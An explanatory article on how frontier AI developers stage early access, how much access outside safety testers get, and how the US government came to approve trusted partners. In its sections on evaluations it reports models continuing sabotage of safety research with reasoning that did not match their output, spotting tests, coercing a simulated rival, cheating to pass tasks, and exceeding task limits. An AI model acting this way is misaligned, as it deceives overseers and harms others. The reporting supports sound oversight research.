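# Early access to frontier AI models before release: who gets it, what leaks and whether it is fair

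## What is early access to a frontier model, and why is it given in stages?

Early access to an AI model is permission to use the model, or to see information about it, before its general release. General release is the point at which any paying customer or member of the public can use the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, usually open a new model first to their own staff, then to government testers, independent evaluators, chosen companies and journalists, and finally to the public. People who receive the same version of the model, with the same permissions and from the same date, form an access tier. A recipient's access window is the time between their first use of the model and its general release.

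Giving access in stages gives a developer time to find dangers while few people can exploit them. It also gives a small group knowledge or abilities that others lack. Stock markets, statistics agencies that show ministers unpublished figures, and journals that brief reporters under embargo have dealt with the same problem for much longer.

### History

An early case is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI published it in four sizes over nine months. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came last. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate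 others by email or automate abuse on social media, and it wanted to learn from each size before publishing the next.

Four research organisations got access to GPT-2 before its full release. They signed a non-commercial legal agreement to receive the model, or drew text from the larger versions through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists and extremists might use the model. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on its biases and on ways to detect its output. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse and eventually published every version. By then, a student in Munich had replicated GPT-2 and decided against publishing it, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that, with the smaller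 versions already public, keeping the larger ones secret could not stop a motivated imitator. How much time a staged release provides depends on how quickly others can build the same thing.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 still ended with the company giving the model's files away. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022), at the University of Oxford, proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them its files, which anyone who holds them can copy. A developer can do this by running the model on its own servers and letting users send requests to it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer then needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, through either the software or the procedure for admitting users. Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from escaping those limits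 by retraining the model or building a copy.

Shevlane's example of publishing a model instead of hosting it is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose replies were often offensive. Microsoft published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could therefore do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Developers also cannot recall published information, and recipients can pass it on. With a hosted model, the developer can close a user's account at any time. Today's access tiers depend on hosting because it lets developers give different groups different permissions at the same time. Shevlane replied to the objection that hosting concentrates power in technology companies by saying that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate the companies' decisions.

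The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gave another reason to grant some outsiders early access in its report *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). The report defines differential access as shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Developers had tended to consider what harm a capability could do in the wrong hands, but not which defenders would suffer without it. Attackers may get similar capabilities anyway by using openly available models slightly behind the frontier, stealing an advanced model or building their own. A developer that refuses everyone may therefore leave defenders exposed.

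The institute proposes three levels of access, depending on how dangerous a capability is. It says developers should promote wide access to lower-risk capabilities. For the middle range, they should manage access by vetting users and favouring defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. For the most dangerous capabilities, they should deny access by default and admit only a select few, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that the strictest level would exclude many organisations that could use the model to defend themselves better.

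Early access has since expanded well beyond four university groups with a research agreement. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations, access to Claude Mythos Preview as a "head start" in securing their software. The main worry had shifted from fake news to computer break-ins, and the recipients now included firms with large commercial interests.

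A developer, a government or both select the trusted partners, the organisations that use a model before its general release. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved partners, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Earlier that month, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had directed officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

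### The months before a release

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, illustrates most of the tiers in order. The schedule varies from release to release, and one organisation can belong to several tiers.

A company's own staff get access first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for business customers, dates the internal rollout to "weeks before launch". Internal access was also given in stages. On 7 August the company said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, and it paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the launch, describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether the model stays within its instructions and which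 it had to pass before internal use. Astra then went through a period of restricted deployment before staff in general could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because a sufficiently capable model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. In the earlier Hugging Face incident, AI agents running a cybersecurity test had compromised a third party's systems.

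Government safety institutes and independent evaluators, which both test advanced models, usually get access in the last weeks or days before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some institutes may get no access at all. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not let the UK institute test their new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month.

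Red-teamers work over the same period. They attack the model as an adversary would, looking for harmful or unintended behaviour, and developers use what they find to fix the safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI combined its own attacks with outside testing, including work with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools.

Trusted partners get access after the testers, or while testing is still under way. Two days before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a small group of "alpha testers" would be first to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders would join them later through Daybreak Blue, part of OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence. Fortune (2026) reported that the alpha testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them.

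Commercial testers and reviewers tend to get access near the end. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said it was integrating Astra "on launch day" and already had results from an internal benchmark, which suggests that its engineers had used the model beforehand. Journalists may receive information about a model without getting access to it. Franzen (2026) based the VentureBeat article *'Welcome to the AGI era'* on launch materials OpenAI had supplied in advance and a closed press briefing on the morning of the launch.

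The public got access to Astra last. On 3 September OpenAI wrote that it was releasing the model "today", but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would have it first and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "in the coming days". They could use it by the next week, but in a more restricted version, since OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for testers and vetted defenders. General release therefore ends early access to the model as a whole, but some groups can still have capabilities that the public does not.

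### Three purposes

Developers give early access in order to find dangers, to give defenders a head start, and to collect feedback and publicity. A single group of early users cannot serve all three purposes well, because each requires different people, a different version of the model, and a different length of time.

Testers looking for dangers need to be skilled at making a model misbehave and free to report what they see. They need a version without the usual refusals, because when a model refuses to write an attack program, they cannot tell whether it is unable to write one or has only been trained to refuse. They also need time. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually catch only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

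The same paper acknowledges that a long window has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what the evaluators tested. Testers therefore need a second look at the finished safeguards close to release, but they do not always get one. Before the release of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, the British institute could not properly check the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own red-teaming had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), but outsiders had no independent confirmation of this.

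A head start should go to people who can repair things: maintainers of widely used software, operators of power or payment systems, and security firms that protect many clients. They need the dangerous capability itself, because owners find flaws with the same skill that attackers use. The cyber results that OpenAI published for Astra come from the Daybreak Blue configuration, while ordinary users have a weaker one. The right length for the head start depends on how long it takes to find flaws, write patches and install them, and on how soon attackers will have a comparable model. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, so defenders who get early access can also become customers.

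Product feedback and publicity require much less. Customers and reviewers should have the version that the public will get, because their opinions of any other version would be misleading. A few days may be enough for them to try it on familiar work. On its page for businesses, OpenAI quotes praise from Cognition and other companies and reports that a video of developers' first impressions drew over 550,000 views in four days. Even sincere praise can be weak evidence about danger, since these users were not asked to look for it.

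### What can leak, and what people call unfair

A leak occurs when a model, information about it, or test material reaches people not entitled to it. A leak of the model itself is the hardest to undo. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the file of learned parameters) later. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, which ended the planned stage of hosted-only access.

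Information about a model can leak even if the model stays on its server. A tester may learn how the safeguards work and how to get past them, which would help an attacker. A skilled user can work out parts of the model's design from some technical outputs, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They consider deliberate leaks by evaluators unlikely and think technical and legal safeguards can contain most of the risk.

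Test material usually goes the other way, from the people who write the tests to the developer. If questions or answers end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second set from 20 newer flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. This doesn't show that anyone leaked the first test, since material about known flaws may be public anyway, but a developer that doubts a test has to replace it either way.

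Some complaints about fairness concern who is chosen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the US government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation qualifies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America. The government finished its framework for testing models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

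Other critics focus on the advantage that early access gives to those selected. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warned of competitive consequences for businesses that set themselves apart by adopting new technology early. Publishing the selection criteria would not resolve this complaint, because a bank that receives a model a month before its rivals has a head start even if the selection was fair.

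The remaining complaint is that testers who depend on a developer for access to its next model have a reason to be gentle about the current one, even if nobody has threatened them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a wide-ranging academic report, raised this problem years before governments began approving recipients. It warned that auditors might appear to risk their early access if they shared unflattering outputs. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access, so that testers would not owe their place to the company whose model they were criticising.

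## What do outside safety testers get before a release?

What outside testers can find depends on what the developer gives them. A company might give an evaluator three days to put questions to the finished product, or a month with a version that has no safeguards, along with the company's own test results. It could call either arrangement external testing. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe access in three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

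### The model, the information and the time

Testers with black-box access send the model requests and read its answers. They may also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each word it wrote. It also lets testers fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose). Testers with white-box access can read and change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. They can also use its gradients, which show how a small change inside the network would alter the result. Testers can do all of this through an interface to the developer's servers or on its premises, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the model's files.

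Information covers the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own evaluations and its safeguards. For each subject, Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For the developer's evaluations, minimal disclosure can be a bare statement about the results. For example, OpenAI once assured METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models can work on their own, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's. With substantial disclosure, testers also learn the methods and sample sizes. Comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts, which testers need to check whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

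Testers with only a few days cannot make much use of a large set of documents. Seeing the model's word probabilities can make up for some of the lost time, because testers learn more from each answer and need fewer of them. But some problems, such as backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger), are very hard to find from answers alone, even for someone who has the whole training dataset.

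### What testers can detect at each level

Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels. AL1 gives testers black-box access and mostly minimal information, but still far more than a customer gets. Testers receive a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and copies saved at different points in training. They see the raw chain of thought, which helps them tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. They can also switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. This access lets them find obvious weaknesses and estimate what the model would do for someone who got past its safeguards.

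Rare behaviour is much harder to detect this way. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a product with millions of users could produce it regularly. Failing to detect a danger that exists is called a false negative. False negatives can also occur when a safeguard hides a capability, when a limit on requests stops testers from running enough trials, or when testers lack the time to build the software tools that would let the model perform at its best.

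AL2 adds grey-box access and more substantial information. With word probabilities, testers can calculate how likely a particular answer is instead of waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning on suitable examples can bring out capabilities that the model has but does not show, such as knowledge it has learned not to reveal, which gives testers a better estimate of the most the model can do. Testers also see how the classifiers respond to each request, so they can search for gaps more systematically. They still lack full access to the model's internals, which could help them discover whether it is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

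At AL3, testers get white-box access and comprehensive information, including the company's full internal reports and the thresholds at which its filters act. They can look for activity inside the model that is associated with dishonesty, or alter that activity to provoke behaviour that ordinary requests would not. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results. Their evidence comes largely from models whose files are public, because no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for today's companies, which have already provided many of its components at various times.

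The levels are less clear about time. The paper describes AL1 testers as too rushed to design new tests, yet its summary of the level gives them at least 20 business days, because Charnock and colleagues treat that as the minimum under the European Union's code of practice. AL2 has the same minimum, and AL3 requires more. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is below the minimum for even the lowest level.

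### What independent evaluators have received

Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. METR had one of the longer periods, four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Developers have since published a good deal about which versions testers used, but less about how long testers had access.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview does not give the number of days that outside testing lasted. METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the model before its release. Other partners, whom Anthropic did not name, worked with early snapshots. In one test, the model had to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project. It found four, while its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic said the model missed the fifth partly because it judged its own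 ideas poorly and partly because each experiment took so long that it had time for only a few.

The cyber tests may also have understated what the model can do. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert over 10 hours, but it failed a simulated attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. Its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so it might have succeeded with a higher limit. Anthropic therefore described both the cyber and the research results as lower bounds.

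Outside tests of Mythos Preview's alignment depended on access to its chain of thought. The testers placed the model partway through tasks in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its output, which the testers could not have known from the output alone. They saw no sabotage in tasks where none had already begun. However, when asked, the model could tell evaluations from real use with 74–78% accuracy, so it may have behaved well because it recognised a test. Anthropic's own researchers looked inside the model for unspoken signs of this recognition. AL3 would let outsiders do this kind of work.

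Andon Labs tested an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released. In its simulation of competing vending-machine businesses, that version made a rival dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off the supplies to control the rival's prices. Anthropic expected the final model to behave somewhat better, but wrote that it regretted being unable to give Andon Labs access to check.

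OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores to judge that Sol was not far beyond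 other leading models.

Even generous access does not guarantee a usable measurement. METR worried that further training might teach models to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitors. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

Published reports probably understate how much testing happens. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists only two evaluations with developers in 2026, of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It omits Mythos Preview, which METR also tested.

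### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. But it depends on companies to volunteer their models, and what they provide has varied widely.

In one of the best cases, Anthropic had by September 2025 given government researchers systems from several stages of development, configurations it did not offer to the public, and data from its classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. Charnock and colleagues cite this work and a similar arrangement at OpenAI as examples of AL2.

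The institute had much less time with Claude Fable 5, the general-use version of a model that Anthropic also offered to trusted partners, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that tests of the final launch version lasted about two days. Within a few hours, the testers found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about software flaws. By the end they had extended it to attacks with several steps, but had not completed a long one. The institute called its results interim and the testing window "compressed". It warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the effort its testers needed, since they also had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

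The institute reportedly got no access to Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it to approved partners on 1 September 2026. According to the Financial Times, as cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and comparable American organisations did have access. Anthropic released the same model for general use, with stricter safeguards, as Fable 5.1. It has not publicly explained its decision on Mythos 5.1. The institute can still test the model later, but too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

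In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a British government spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the institute found Astra sometimes went beyond a task's limits even when the instructions stated them explicitly. In a minority of cases, it carried out simulated attacks on software suppliers.

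TNW suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Later in September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reported to be planning to withhold new models from the institute, which suggests a wider change. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had predicted such a change, arguing that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory.

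The table compares some of the access that outside testers have had to models released since August 2025.

| Model and version | Tester | Time before release | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Four weeks | Black-box, with chain of thought | METR |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early snapshots | Unnamed partners | Not given | Black-box, with chain of thought in alignment tests | Anthropic |
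| GPT-5.6 Sol, final and "railfree" versions | METR | Not given | Black-box, with chain of thought and some internal information | METR |
| Claude Fable 5, launch version | UK AI Security Institute | About two days | Black-box tests of safeguards | SC Media |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AI Security Institute | None | None before release | TNW |

None of these entries clearly reaches AL2. GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to AL1 in the versions and reasoning that METR could use, but the number of days METR had isn't given, so it's unclear whether the access met AL1's standard for time.

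### Agreements with the US government

The American counterpart of the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, as MeriTalk reported. These covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies.

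NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This eliminates one common cause of false negatives, which is that safeguards can hide a capability the model has. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can presumably use secret material that they could not send to a company's ordinary servers. Experts from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

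CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also cover assessments after release, and NIST does not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, how long they lasted, or whether testers could examine the models' internals. It is therefore unclear where the agreements fall on the scale from AL1 to AL3.

The American arrangements, like the British ones, began as voluntary agreements (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). The executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary government window of up to 30 days. CAISI differs in practice because it belongs to the government with the most influence over these companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion of the British institute from testing Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent",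 partly because he thinks the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, the companies are giving the best access to the team with less capacity.

### The European code

The European Union has set out expectations about access in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which describes how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a copy of the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering.

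Appendix 3.4 of the safety chapter lists the resources evaluation teams should get, and Appendix 3.5 extends the list to outside evaluators. Testers should have "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about training data and earlier evaluations, and enough computing power to repeat their tests. Appendix 3.4 describes "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate amount of time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

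Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as a requirement, but the sentence begins with "For example", so a signatory could argue that a particular test needs less time. The words "as appropriate" leave similar room for argument about access to the model's internals. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

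The code is firmer about whether outside testing should happen at all. Signatories must involve qualified independent evaluators unless one of two exemptions applies. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that already counts as safe. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must foresee no materially different danger. A much more capable frontier model would be unlikely to meet this test. The second exemption applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

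Appendix 3.5 also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests "without express permission from the evaluators", which reduces the risk of contamination. Evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect any confidential information they receive.

A signatory that uses no outside evaluator has to justify this in its Model Report, the risk assessment it sends to the EU's AI Office. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and has received an interim report, the full version can arrive up to 15 business days later, when customers may already be using the model.

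## Who chooses the companies that may use a model early?

Safety testers get a model early to report on it, while trusted partners get it early to use in their own work. In April 2026 Anthropic chose its own trusted partners. By the end of June the US government had to approve partners before developers could give them access, and it has since refused to release the partners' names or the rules.

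### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven launch partners. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software; and one bank, JPMorganChase. Most of them make products that many other organisations rely on. Anthropic described the other 40 or more members only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure.

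Anthropic charged members $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Claude Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI later priced GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 and $30. To offset the cost, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It also set aside $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were also launch partners.

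The criteria became more specific on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its first 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from over 15 countries and from industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Many were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations run. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

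These criteria measure how much damage an attack would do, and Anthropic made the estimates itself. They leave out how badly an organisation needs help. A single rural hospital with no security staff would rank low, even though an attack could be disastrous for its patients.

Anthropic did not think 200 members were enough. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities, and it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It held off on general release because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong and precise enough safeguards. Meanwhile, it planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program, which would give many more organisations similar capabilities for specific defensive tasks. But adding members would not help much unless the flaws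 they found could be fixed. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them.

OpenAI ran a similar initiative called Daybreak, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. OpenAI also applied controls to each account. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check answers as the model writes them and reviews of an account's conversations for persistent misuse. OpenAI added "differentiated access", which leaves sensitive capabilities open for defensive work without giving them to everyone by default.

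Officials in Washington were taking an interest in these lists before Glasswing's expansion. On 1 May Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the administration was shaping policy on who gets the most advanced systems. Four days later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) said the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper. The government's relations with Anthropic were already bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after talks broke down over how the military could use its AI in classified settings. Yet by May the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around that label. Anthropic said it had prepared the June expansion in "close collaboration" with the US government, among others, so officials may have had some influence on the second list too.

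### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a test for dangerous models and a framework through which developers could share them.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models meet it and become "covered frontier models". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens would not qualify on that ground. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free not to tell a company where the threshold lies.

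Under section 3(b)(i), a developer can approach the government while a model is still under development to find out whether the model qualifies.

Section 3(b)(ii) allows the developer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts the 30 days back from the day the partners are due to get the model, though news reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. If a developer planned to admit partners on 1 October and the public on 1 November, officials could have the model from the start of September, two months before ordinary customers. According to an analysis on the legal news site Mondaq, the 30 days replaced a 90-day review that the administration had considered.

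Section 3(b)(iii) would let developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners", in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The clause has no criteria for partners, no procedure for organisations that want to apply, and no rule for cases where a developer wants a partner that officials reject.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one through this order anyway, because that would have required a new law from Congress or an existing statute, which the order does not invoke. It argued that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt without either. Under its closing provisions, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce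 against the government in court, so an organisation left off a partner list could not use the order to challenge the decision.

Section 2 of the order points towards wider access. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Few of these organisations would meet Glasswing's test, which is whether an attack would affect 100 million people.

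### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by a different route, an export control directive. It covered Fable 5, which was on general release, and Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

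The government did not publish its reasons. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* links the decision to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse than the technique Anthropic described.

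Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. According to a letter from five senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the department allowed a partial restoration of Mythos 5 to a defined set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. For several days, the approved partners could use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while the public could not use even Fable 5, the safer one. The government did not disclose who the partners were, according to Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that has since sued for the information.

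Anthropic did not regain full control over who could use its models early when the government lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting them that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. The Atlantic Council reported that Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations, but Glasswing had just admitted members from more than 15 countries. Those members presumably kept Mythos Preview, since the directive covered only the two newer models, but foreign members could not expect to get its successor.

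The government put softer pressure on OpenAI. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, but instead began with the preview for about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. OpenAI described the recipients as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if it only told the government who they were. But Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the administration was approving access customer by customer.

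In its announcement, OpenAI objected that a process like this keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable procedure. OpenAI had rated Sol below the "critical" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. It also had its own reason for releasing in phases, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. On 8 July, 12 days into the preview, Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch "the green light".

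### Who approves the partner lists?

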